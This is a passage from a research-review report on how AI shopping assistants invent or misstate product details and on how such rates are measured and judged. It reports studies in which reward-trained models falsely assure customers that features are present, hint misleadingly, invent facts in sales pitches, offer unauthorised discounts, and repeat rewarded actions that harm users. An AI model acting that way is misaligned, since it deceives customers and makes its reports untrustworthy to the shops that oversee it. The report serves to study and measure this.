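| GPT-4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 1.7 | 1.1 |

These counts include mistakes other than invention, such as calling a feature optional when the customer was supposed to reject it.

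In one conversation generated by LLaMA-2, a customer is shopping for a laptop cooling pad. The prompt specified only that the customer wanted the brand Kootek and didn't want white. The conversation also covers a blue finish, adjustable mounts, LED lights, USB ports and the type of fan. Li and colleagues count these details as invented, but nearly all of them appear in the name of the product the seller finally recommends. The model may have created preferences to match that name. The seller's claim at the end that the pad "fits your budget" is more clearly invented, because the customer never mentioned a budget.

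These are old models, and they were instructed to use a list of features, not to admit that something was missing. The conversations show that giving a model a list doesn't confine it to that list, but not how often a current model would miss a blank field.

In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models 800 travel problems, such as finding the last train that arrives before sunset. Each problem appeared once alone and once at the end of a chat with a travel assistant, with the same data available both times. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 when the problems appeared alone and substantially lower in the chat.

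Some of the errors contradicted data the model had just received from a search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told a customer that a restaurant was closed on Thursdays when the search result showed it was open. Qwen3-30B said that trains ran every 30 minutes when they ran every hour, then filled the gaps in the timetable with departures that didn't exist. Kartáč and colleagues noticed that models in the chat often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards, which may explain the invented departures.

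The chat also contained the opposite mistake, a form of over-refusal. DeepSeek V3.2 asked a customer which hotel they were staying at, although the conversation already included that information.

Kartáč and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Performance improved when they combined the customer's messages into one, and fell when they spread a separate problem over several turns. Removing the descriptions of the search and booking tools also often helped. Telling the models to take more time over problems that needed reasoning helped some models, but a large gap remained.

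Checking whether a record lists a lining is much easier than planning a route or calculating a fare, so the drop may be smaller for product questions. Kartáč and colleagues didn't test missing data or report how often the models made up facts. But their results are a good reason not to assume that a model which admits a gap in a single-question test will also admit one late in a chat. A shop could check this by asking about the same blank attribute in the first message of one conversation and the tenth message of another.

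## Whether instructions hold when the model is rewarded for pleasing or selling

Even a model that detects the blank lining field may name a lining if its training has rewarded reassuring answers. Whether prompting works therefore depends partly on why models invent details. If the model overlooks the gap or hasn't been told that the shop wants it mentioned, a clear instruction should solve most of the problem. But if training has rewarded the model for inventing details, the instruction has to overcome that learned tendency.

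Tests that give no credit for abstaining reward a model for giving any answer rather than none. Rewarding it for pleasing shoppers or making sales favors a particular answer, since someone who asks whether a phone will fit in a jacket pocket, for example, is usually hoping for a "yes".

When a model wrongly tells a shopper that a phone will fit in a pocket, it may be inventing the answer because the product record doesn't give the pocket's size. But if the record says that the pocket is 14 centimetres deep and the phone is 16 centimetres long, the model is contradicting information it has, which is closer to lying. An instruction to admit gaps covers only the first case.

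### Ratings given before the jacket arrives

Shops often ask for a rating as soon as a chat ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this rating measures what the shopper expects to happen, and that the assistant's words shape that expectation. As far as they know, companies that train shopping assistants on customer feedback use these immediate ratings.

Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if the phone fits, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. Let q be the shopper's confidence that the phone will fit, and p the real chance that it will. The purchase then looks and turns out like this, on average:

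- value the shopper expects at the end of the chat: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1
- value after delivery: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Suppose the pocket field is blank and 40% of similar jackets have a big enough pocket. An assistant that says "yes" might make the shopper 90% confident, so the chat scores 0.8. The average score after delivery is −0.2, because the answer raised the shopper's confidence, q, without changing the pocket. An assistant that says the information is missing and loses the sale scores 0 both times. The invented "yes" therefore scores higher than the admission before delivery and lower after it.

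Even if the shop waits until delivery to score answers, the model can still have a reason to guess. If 70% of similar jackets had a big enough pocket, an unsupported "yes" would score 0.4 on average, more than admitting it didn't know. The shop would have to penalise unsupported guesses separately.

### What happened when the feature was missing

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, tested this with Marketplace, a dataset of 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios. In each scenario, the assistant has data on eight attributes for each of three products of the same type, such as televisions or microwaves. The customer can see only the prices and asks about a feature they need.

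Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each scenario and wrote three versions of its data, in which the requested feature was present, absent or unknown, making 3,600 scenarios in total. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to find the feature there, so the assistant has the most to gain from a false "yes".

They compared two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after training on customer satisfaction. The satisfied customers were simulated. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, read conversations from two shops and picked the one whose service it preferred. A language model then sorted the assistants' replies by what they said about the feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

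| Feature in the data | Training | Said it was present | Said it was unclear | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Before | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% |
| Unknown | After | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Absent | Before | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
| Absent | After | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |
| Present | Before | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Present | After | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Even before this training, the model made an unsupported claim in 37.7% of the unknown cases, sometimes that the feature was there and sometimes that it wasn't. Ignorance or a general habit of guessing could explain those claims, but can't easily explain how they changed after training. If the model had only become more likely to guess, its unsupported denials should have increased along with its unsupported assurances. Instead, the denials fell from 16.8% to 5.8%, because the training taught the model to answer "yes".

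It also taught the model to contradict its data. False assurances rose by 56.1 percentage points when the feature was absent and by 63.6 points when it was unknown. Llama-2-7B changed similarly, with assurances about unknown features rising from 22.3% to 79.1%.

In one scenario, a customer wants the cheapest microwave with a quick-start button. Two of the three microwaves have one, at $471 and $566. The data for the third, at $377, doesn't specify whether it has one. Before the training, Llama-3-8B named the right two and said the third was unclear, although it muddled their prices. Afterwards, it told the customer that all three had the button and recommended the $377 model.

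The prompt in these scenarios tells the assistant to base its recommendations strictly on the three available products, but it has no rule about missing features and doesn't forbid making them up. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a reward for satisfaction can push a small model towards invention, but not whether a prompt like the strong one for the rain jacket would have restrained it.

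### What the model believed and what it claimed

The training could have worked by confusing the model about which products had which features. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether the product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then compared beliefs with claims, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

r is the correlation between the model's belief that the feature is present and its claim to the customer. If claims follow beliefs closely, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. A consistent liar would have an r near −1 and also score near 0, because lying consistently requires keeping track of the truth. The index approaches 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated. Its name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with no regard for whether it is true.

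Training on satisfaction raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The extra assurances came especially when the model gave "yes" a low probability. The association between the data and the claims also fell, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model could still mostly tell what was true but became less committed to reporting it.

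That conclusion is more secure for absent features than for unknown ones. The belief question allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model could not answer that the data didn't specify a quick-start button, even if it had correctly detected this. It might lean towards "yes" because most microwaves have one. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that the probability of a single token may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. Still, the result fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that other small models often encoded internally that an answer was missing but answered anyway.

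### Reassurance without a checkable claim

Some of the trained model's replies misled customers without stating a false feature. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Two of the products had one, but the data for the cheapest product, at $268, didn't specify a filter type. The trained model recommended that vacuum as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its bagless design, but didn't mention that the filter type was unknown.

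Another customer insisted on an OLED television. The product data listed no panel type for two of the televisions, and the trained model wrote they could potentially offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Those are selling points of OLED screens, so the customer could easily take the reply as a "yes", though the model never described either television as OLED.

A checker that compares claims with the record would block little in either reply, since the vacuum is in fact bagless. Yet such replies seem to do at least as much damage as plain inventions. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse a purchase turned out when the reply contained each fault, on a scale where a wrong purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0.

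| Fault in the reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True but misleading statement | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claim | −0.58 | −0.53 |

These are associations, and they depend on a language model's judgment of which replies were misleading. When ten people judged each of 30 replies from a related test, they barely agreed about misleading statements. The language model matched the majority's view 70% of the time on misleading statements and 90% of the time on unverified claims.

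If a shop blocks invented features but keeps rewarding satisfaction, the model may well learn to hint at them instead. Nobody has tested this directly. The vacuum and television examples suggest that a model can learn to hint even without a checker to avoid, and adding a checker would give it another reason to do so.

### Collecting the rating after the outcome

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose collecting the rating after the customer learns how the purchase turned out. Waiting for real customers to receive their goods would be slow and would expose them to bad advice, so the researchers simulate the outcome. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then predicts what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. After seeing this prediction, the simulated customer says which shop gave better service.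 The predicting model doesn't rely on the assistant's claims, so exaggeration can't improve the predicted outcome.

The timing of the ratings made a large difference to Llama-2-7B. With ratings at the end of the chat, its average satisfaction score was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average result of the purchases was −0.71. With ratings after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average result was 0.18. The benefit remained even with a fairly crude simulation, in which Llama-2-7B predicted the outcomes itself instead of a model ten times its size, and the average result was 0.12.

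Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person was given one of ten shopping tasks that required a particular product feature. They asked the assistant about it by choosing from set questions, rated the service and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, gave a second rating and chose whether to keep or return the product.

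| | Trained on ratings at the end of the chat | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A shop that looked only at those ratings would not have known that one assistant was misleading most of its customers. This agrees with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people can hardly tell from an answer's wording whether it is wrong. The participants weren't spending their own money, and the ten tasks cover few kinds of product, but the gap in regret is too large to be due to chance.

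The training carried over slightly to other subjects. On a set of hallucination tests unrelated to the simulated shop, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.44, the version trained on early ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained on later ratings scored 0.50.

Some faults take longer than one delivery to appear, such as a waterproof coating that wears off. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how far a rating can be off when it covers only the first N periods of use. When it compares two assistants, the error is at most

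γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in a single period, and γ is the weight that each period carries relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and results between −1 and 1 each month, the limit is about 6.3 after 10 months and 0.09 after 50. This is a worst case. A shopper discovers whether a phone fits the pocket on the first day.

An assistant trained on later ratings can still conceal a cheaper option. One simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, and the data for a third, at $584, didn't include this information. The assistant trained on early ratings said that the $584 dishwasher had adjustable racks. The one trained on later ratings made nothing up about it, but told the customer that only the $950 dishwasher met the requirement. The customer bought it and found that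 the racks did adjust. Liang and colleagues score a suitable purchase by dividing the lowest suitable price by the price paid, so this one gets 770/950, or 0.81. The customer learned only about the product they bought, so their rating couldn't reflect the $180 they could have saved.

A false "no" goes undetected in the same way. A shopper who hears that no jacket has a big enough pocket will leave without finding out that one did. In the study with real people, too, participants who bought nothing received no further information.

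### Rewarding the sale itself

A shop might reward a model for sales rather than ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this while instructing the models to be truthful throughout. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. The prompt asked for a pitch that encourages customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

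For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two pitches and 20 simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the customers from short biographies, and the published examples are film characters. El and Zou then trained the models either on the winning pitches alone or on those pitches while also learning to predict the customers' comments on both. They tested the trained models on another 1,024 products.

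One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The original model's pitch didn't mention the case's material. After training on winning pitches, the model mentioned "high-quality materials". After training that included the comments, it described the case as made of a "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description doesn't mention silicone, so the model was guessing, even if the case is silicone, and it did so despite the instruction to stay true to the description.

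To count such cases, El and Zou had GPT-4o flag pitches that might amount to unfair or deceptive selling under American consumer law.

| Model and training | Customer choices won against the original model | Pitches flagged | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 0.91% | – |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.08% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.52% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
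| Llama, original | – | 2.28% | – |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.26% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.93% | 2.60% | +14.0% |

The relative changes sound much more alarming than the absolute ones. Out of 1,024 pitches, the number flagged rose from about 9 to about 15 (1.43%) for Qwen and from about 23 to about 27 (2.60%) for Llama.

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Training on winning pitches raised sales by 6.3% and flagged pitches by 5.7%. Training that included comments raised sales by 5.9% and flagged pitches by 14.0%. Qwen had the largest relative rise in flagged pitches but almost no gain in sales, so it is hard to argue that deception won customers over.

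The 14.0% figure is also fragile because the whole difference comes from one round of grading. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times. In two rounds, it flagged exactly 2.54% of pitches from both the original Llama and the one trained with comments. In the other round, it flagged 1.76% of the original model's pitches and 2.73% of the trained model's.

A repeat of the experiment, with customers defined by facts such as age and income instead of biographies, provides better evidence. Training with comments raised the share of Llama's pitches that were flagged from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the trained model's rate in every round of grading was higher than the original model's in any round. But the same training improved Qwen's sales more than Llama's and hardly changed Qwen's share of flagged pitches, so a model can learn to sell better without misrepresenting much more.

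El and Zou checked whether real people preferred the same pitches as the simulated customers. Given pairs of pitches for 49 products, 38 people preferred the pitch from the Llama trained with comments in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The p-value calculation treats each choice as independent, although the same people and pitches appear many times, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. The study also doesn't show whether people liked the invented details in particular. Neither the real nor the simulated customers received a product, so they couldn't reject a pitch because the product turned out to be made of a different material.

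El and Zou gave every version of the models the truthfulness instruction, so they had no comparison group without it. The instruction may have prevented many inventions. A stricter one, such as requiring the model to quote the description for every material it names, might have prevented the silicone claim too. An experiment that crossed a weak and a strong prompt with early and late ratings would answer the question much more directly, especially on a current leading model, since all the training experiments here used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

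### Incentives that arrive through the prompt

Most shops rent a model and never train it, but they can still create an incentive through the role they give it. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sell More, Play Less*, tested 15 models as salespeople in 1,805 conversations with simulated buyers. The sales prompt includes the rule "Do not invent facts", but the researchers saw models occasionally offer discounts that weren't in the product script, though they don't say how often.

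Su and colleagues' scoring may hide invented details. Half of each score is the buyer's interest at the end of the conversation, and the other half is a language model's rating of how far the seller advanced the deal. That model receives the seller's goal and the conversation but not the product script, so it can't check a discount against the script. In a conversation about running shoes, DeepSeek-Chat scored 8.5 and GPT-4o scored 4.2. Su and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-Chat's performance partly to "beneficial hallucinations", plausible details that weren't in the script but helped close the deal. In the published excerpt, DeepSeek-Chat tells the buyer, "We have your size in stock", although the buyer hasn't mentioned a size.

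Scores in tests like this depend heavily on the simulated buyer. Su and colleagues tested the 15 models with GPT-4o as the buyer, then with a model they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English. GPT-4o was easier to persuade than the trained buyer, which could act impatient. In one conversation, the trained buyer told a seller to stop messaging after a second round of discounts and low-stock warnings. A model trained with an easily persuaded buyer could learn habits that put real customers off.

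Liang and colleagues also tested incentives that come from the prompt alone, by telling models to serve both the user and a company with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling models to reason before answering did not reliably help. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unverified claims by 16.4% but lowered those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. The strong prompt for the rain jacket gives a narrower instruction, to copy each value or write "null", which leaves a model less room to build a sales case than general reasoning does.

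Memory can also give an assistant an incentive, because some agents save past conversations with the customers' feedback and consult them when a similar request comes in. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated whatever had scored well even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings might start offering refunds nobody had asked for.

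Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, and they counted harmful choices of every kind, not just invented facts. But a shop runs a similar risk if its prompt includes saved chats in which "yes, your phone will fit" earned five stars and "the listing doesn't say" earned two. The model then sees examples of guessing being rewarded, alongside a rule against it.

The most encouraging evidence that instructions hold comes from a test of whether models lie about facts they have been given. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had six leading models play a seller with a full file on the product, including the product's known defects. A scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and software compared each answer with the file and marked it accurate, misleading or false. The 1,350 scenarios varied in product quality, the reward for selling and the prompt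 wording, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

Product quality had the largest effect on how often models misled the buyer, averaging 0.087 on the scale Zaman and colleagues use. The effect of prompt wording averaged 0.026, and that of reward size 0.010. Models were most likely to mislead when an honest answer would have lost the sale. All six models complied when the prompt prohibited manipulation.

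This differs sharply from the simulated shop, where training on satisfaction made Llama-3-8B claim in 67.9% of cases that absent features were present. The models in the seller test are far more capable, and their reward was only described in their prompts. Instructions seem to overcome a promised reward much more easily than one that has already changed the model. The seller test also gave the models all the facts they needed to report, so their compliance doesn't show that they would have admitted that a pocket size was missing.

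A model's honesty in other tasks is a poor guide to how honestly it will sell. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how often they manipulated others in each of five tasks, including sales, debate and bargaining. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero, and the correlation between debate and sales was −0.54. Six models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a shop would do better to test its assistant on its own products than to rely on a general honesty score.

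## How often shopping assistants invent details, and how this is measured

A shop that wants to know how often its assistant invents product details has to read a sample of the assistant's conversations and count the invented details. Published rates run from a fraction of a percent to well over half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

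### From replies to a rate

Building a rate takes four steps:

1. Split the assistant's replies into separate claims.
2. Match each claim to the evidence, such as the product record.
3. Label each claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted.
4. Divide the number of faults by a total, which may be the number of claims, turns (single messages from the assistant) or conversations.

The choices made at each step can change the result. Suppose the assistant writes that a rain jacket "costs $90 and has a nylon shell and a polyester mesh lining", and the product listing supports everything except the lining. An auditor who counts the lining as one claim finds one unsupported claim in three, or 33%. Counting "polyester" and "mesh" separately makes it two in four, or 50%. If a customer review confirms that the lining is polyester mesh and the auditor accepts reviews as evidence, the rate is zero.

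The denominator can matter even more. Suppose an auditor reads ten conversations, each with four assistant turns. The 40 turns contain 100 claims, five of which are unsupported.

| | All five in one turn | Each in a different conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 5% | 5% |
| Share of turns | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of conversations | 10% | 50% |

The share of conversations that contain an invented detail is closest to what a shop cares about, because it shows how many shoppers were given one. The share of turns that contain one is easier to collect, but it falls whenever the assistant writes turns that make no claims, such as "What size do you wear?"

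A rate can also cover only the questions that the record can't answer. If one turn in 100 responds to such a question, and the model invents a value in half of those turns, the rate is 50% for those turns but 0.5% for all turns. Chen and colleagues' figure of 63.6% for 12 open models covers only questions that the record can't answer. The same behaviour could produce a rate below 1% in a live shop where most questions have answers.

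### An audit of live conversations

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a rate from real customers. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to a version of the site with no AI agent, one where they could chat with Javo (a model trained for selling), or one where they could chat with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 sites with live-chat staff, a further group could chat with a person. Sixty of the sites were online shops, 25 sold travel and 15 sold services such as language courses, so not all the claims were about physical products.

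The two AI agents had the same chat window, catalogue tools and basic system prompt. The prompt included the rule "Only state facts found in the catalog, availability, price and policy tools." It also included an instruction to pass requests outside the agent's scope to a person but, unlike the strong prompt for the rain jacket, no wording to use when a detail was missing. A shared filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements against the site's data before the visitor saw them. It didn't check materials or measurements, so an invented lining could reach the visitor.

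Auditors reviewed 2,000 conversations from each AI agent and 1,000 from the human staff, without knowing which agent they were reading. The samples were random within each site and month. The auditors marked a turn as containing an unsupported claim if it included a statement about a product, price, availability, delivery or policy that the site's data for that day didn't support.

| | GPT-5.2 | Javo |
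|---|---|---|
| Turns with an unsupported claim | 0.56% | 0.15% |
| Turns with a banned pressure tactic | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Unauthorised offers | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 made an unsupported claim about once in 180 turns, and Javo about once in 670. Both rates were below the 1% limit Tannenbaum had set for the trial.

The label is broader than "fabricated detail" because it also covers claims that contradict the site's data. In the example from the auditors' instructions, the agent promises a sofa in three days when the data gives four to six weeks. The published rate doesn't separate such claims from guesses about information missing from the data. The label is also narrower in one way, since it excludes false stock warnings and invented remarks about what most customers choose, which had a separate label.

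Tannenbaum gives no margin of error for the two rates, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate. If the agents wrote about half of the messages, the auditors read about 6,000 turns by GPT-5.2 and 8,000 by Javo. The rates correspond to about 34 and 12 faulty turns. If turns are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.39% to 0.79% for GPT-5.2 and 0.08% to 0.26% for Javo. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but about 12 faulty turns are too few to show which products or sites cause problems.

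Tannenbaum also doesn't publish a rate of unsupported claims for the staff, although auditors read 1,000 of their conversations. A shop therefore can't tell from this trial whether 0.56% is better or worse than its own employees would manage.

### What 0.56% of turns means for shoppers

If each turn has the same probability p of containing an unsupported claim, and turns are independent, the share of conversations with at least one is

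1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where k is the number of turns the assistant writes. The median conversation had six messages with GPT-5.2 and eight with Javo. Assuming that these medians are typical and that the agent wrote half of the messages, k is 3 for GPT-5.2 and 4 for Javo:

- GPT-5.2: 1 − (1 − 0.0056)³ ≈ 1.7%, or about one conversation in 60
- Javo: 1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁴ ≈ 0.6%, or about one in 170

About 459,500 visitors chatted with GPT-5.2 during the trial. If each had one conversation, around 7,700 of them would have read at least one unsupported claim.

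These are rough estimates. If the message counts cover only the agents' own messages, the shares double to 3.3% and 1.2%. A few very long conversations would also raise them. If unsupported claims tend to cluster, perhaps because one product has a sparse record, fewer conversations would be affected.

Measuring per conversation instead of per turn also narrows the gap between the agents. GPT-5.2's rate is 3.7 times Javo's per turn but 2.8 times per conversation, because Javo's conversations were longer. Some of Javo's extra turns were probably questions, since it asked about the visitor's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2. Questions rarely contain product claims, so asking more of them may partly explain Javo's lower rate per turn. The published results don't include a rate per claim, which would settle this.

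### Why the two agents differed

Tannenbaum attributes differences between the agents to the models themselves, because the agents had the same tools and basic prompt. But GPT-5.2 also received extra sales instructions, which an independent sales trainer spent up to 14 hours writing, to match the time spent on Javo's prompt. The instructions were to find out what visitors need before recommending anything, answer objections with facts from the catalogue and propose a concrete next step.

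The block was meant to make the sales comparison fair, but it makes the comparison of unsupported claims harder to interpret. The instruction to use catalogue facts should discourage invention, but pressure to answer every objection and move towards a sale could encourage it. Liang and colleagues found that unverified claims rose when a prompt told models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's. A third version, with GPT-5.2 and only the basic prompt, would have shown whether the sales instructions mattered.

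Tannenbaum had also picked GPT-5.2 because it scored highest on a simulated sales test among the leading models available in April 2026. A shop choosing a model for accuracy might have picked a different one, and newer models may do better.

Javo's training gives a more direct reason to expect fewer invented details. Javo is based on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. One stage of training favoured replies that were followed by progress towards a sale. That stage alone could teach a model to say anything that leads to a sale, so Javo was also trained on 34,000 examples of limits, such as making no claims absent from the catalogue and offering no unauthorised discounts.

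Tannenbaum tested a version trained without those examples. The sales score comes from Su and colleagues' simulated buyers. The other score is the share of retail tasks the model completed in *τ-bench*, the customer-service test with a written store policy.

| Version | Sales score (0 to 10) | *τ-bench* retail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Javo without the limits | 7.13 | 58% |
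| Javo | 7.01 | 73% |

Leaving out the limits raised the sales score by 0.12 points, which may be chance, since the 95% interval for Javo's own score runs from 6.87 to 7.15. The same change cut the *τ-bench* score by 15 percentage points and left the model worse at store tasks than before sales training. Training the model to sell seems to have made it worse at following the rules, and a fairly small set of examples more than reversed that decline.

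That suggests training shapes this behaviour, but it doesn't show that the 34,000 examples produced the 0.15% rate. No website used the version without them, and an agent can pass *τ-bench* even if it invents a product detail.

In the trial, GPT-5.2, a capable model, had catalogue data and an explicit rule in its prompt against unsupported facts, but it still broke the rule in about one turn in 180. The rule may have prevented far more inventions than that, but every AI agent in the trial had it, so we can't tell from the results how many.

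Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, the company that operates Javo. Many of the websites came through his network of clients and agencies. He doesn't claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed, and he doesn't report how often two auditors agreed on a label. In the comparison with human staff, the permitted shortfall in sales is 10% in the plan but 7% in the results, though the outcome passes under either figure. Blind auditing is a safeguard, but somebody who sells neither Javo nor GPT-5.2 needs to confirm the gap between them. The GPT-5.2 figure is still a useful example of what a shop might get from a rented model with ordinary controls.

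### Scores for whole shopping sessions

Most research on shopping assistants reports quality scores instead of how often they invent details. *RealWorldShop*, a test from JD.com researchers, covers 3.28 million real products and about 1,200 shopping scenarios. GPT-5.5 grades each dialogue using the record of the agent's searches. Its scores include 0, 1 or 2 for the accuracy of the recommendations and for the quality of the agent's reasons. An invented detail, such as a jacket's lining, could lower either score, but so could a poor choice of jacket or a vague explanation.

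| Set-up | Recommendations | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt only | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompt only | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, extra training | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, extra training and control software | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| The same, without the final checks | 1.26 | 1.16 |

Removing the final checks lowered the score for reasons by 0.15 and the score for recommendations by only 0.05. This would be expected if the checks were removing unsupported claims, since an invented detail is more likely to appear in the explanation than in the choice of product. However, the researchers removed other safeguards at the same time, so the checks may not account for the whole drop.

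GPT-5 scored highest on both measures with only a prompt, which is some support for relying on a capable model. But it completed fewer sessions successfully than the smaller model with training and software (71% against 82%). A shop could therefore rank the two differently depending on whether it judges single replies or the outcome of the whole session.

To check the grader, GPT-5.5, the researchers had people assess 150 sessions. It matched the reviewers' scores exactly in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the measure. That is good agreement for scores of general quality, but it would be much too low for measuring a fault that occurs in one turn in 180, because disagreements would far outnumber the faults.

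### How well language models find the faults

An LLM judge costs much less than a team of auditors, and the same kind of judge can check replies before shoppers see them. *PACESHOP* (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges work by planting faults in shopping replies, so its results don't show how often assistants make mistakes.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 4,525 replies, each tailored to a fictional shopper. Each reply has a short overview, some product categories, suggested searches and a list of the evidence behind it. Software then made four copies of each reply, with one, two, three and four faults respectively. Because code inserted the faults, the researchers knew what each one was and where it appeared.

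Of the seven kinds of fault, three concern evidence:

- an invented product feature, such as a sentence about "solar charging support"
- citations swapped for those of an unrelated reply
- an invented purchase, such as a Dyson hair styler that the shopper never bought.

Seven models judged 3,400 replies, of which 680 were good. Lyu and colleagues summarised how well each judge handled evidence in a grounding score, which combines three shares. These are the swapped citations it identified (a), the invented purchases it identified (b) and the good replies in which it raised no false alarm about evidence (c):

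3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

This formula, the harmonic mean, gives a low score if any one of the three shares is low, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only 0.25.

These are the results with the researchers' own judging prompt, PACEJudge. The last column counts false alarms about any kind of fault.

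| Judge | Grounding score | Good replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.61 | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.08 | 4% |
| Average | 0.62 | 47% |

The grounding score, on which the best two judges did very well, leaves out made-up product features, the fault closest to an invented lining. It also includes swapped citations, which software had largely found already. Each judge received the results of some automatic checks, including whether the cited evidence belonged to the products in question, and swapped citations would normally fail that check. When a reply had a single fault of any of the seven kinds, the judges named the right kind 59% of the time on average.

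The wording of the judge's instructions mattered as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 18% of the good replies when given a simpler prompt that hid the shopper's profile, and 85% when given PACEJudge. A shop that changed its judging prompt could therefore see its measured error rate jump even if the assistant stayed the same.

Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because the label "good" rests mainly on automatic checks of format and citations, and nobody confirmed every statement in every good reply. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, found that a reply's remarks about "lightweight materials" had no direct support in the evidence, but still passed the reply as having only minor issues. A judge that gives one overall verdict could also pass a reply that invents a jacket lining, so a shop should have the judge label each claim separately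 and count the labels.

False alarms do the most damage when real faults are rare. If p is the true share of faulty turns, s the share of them that the judge catches and f the share of sound turns that it wrongly flags, the judge will report a rate of

s × p + f × (1 − p)

An LLM judge that catches every fault but wrongly flags 16% of sound turns would flag 16.5% of turns from an agent whose true fault rate is 0.56%, and 16.1% from one whose true rate is 0.15%. The nearly fourfold difference between the agents would almost disappear. The 16% figure comes from long replies with many parts, and a judge looking only for unsupported claims in a short chat message should do better. Even with false alarms on 1% of sound turns, though, the two reported rates would be 1.6% and 1.1%. A shop can still use an LLM judge to find suspicious turns if people review what it flags and a random sample of what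 it passes.

### Checking claims against the wrong record

A claim can match a product record by coincidence. Many rain jackets have nylon shells, so a model that says "the shell is nylon" will often be right even if it never saw the record. To measure how often this happens, the auditor uses a shuffled control, checking each claim against both the correct record and a randomly chosen one and comparing the results.

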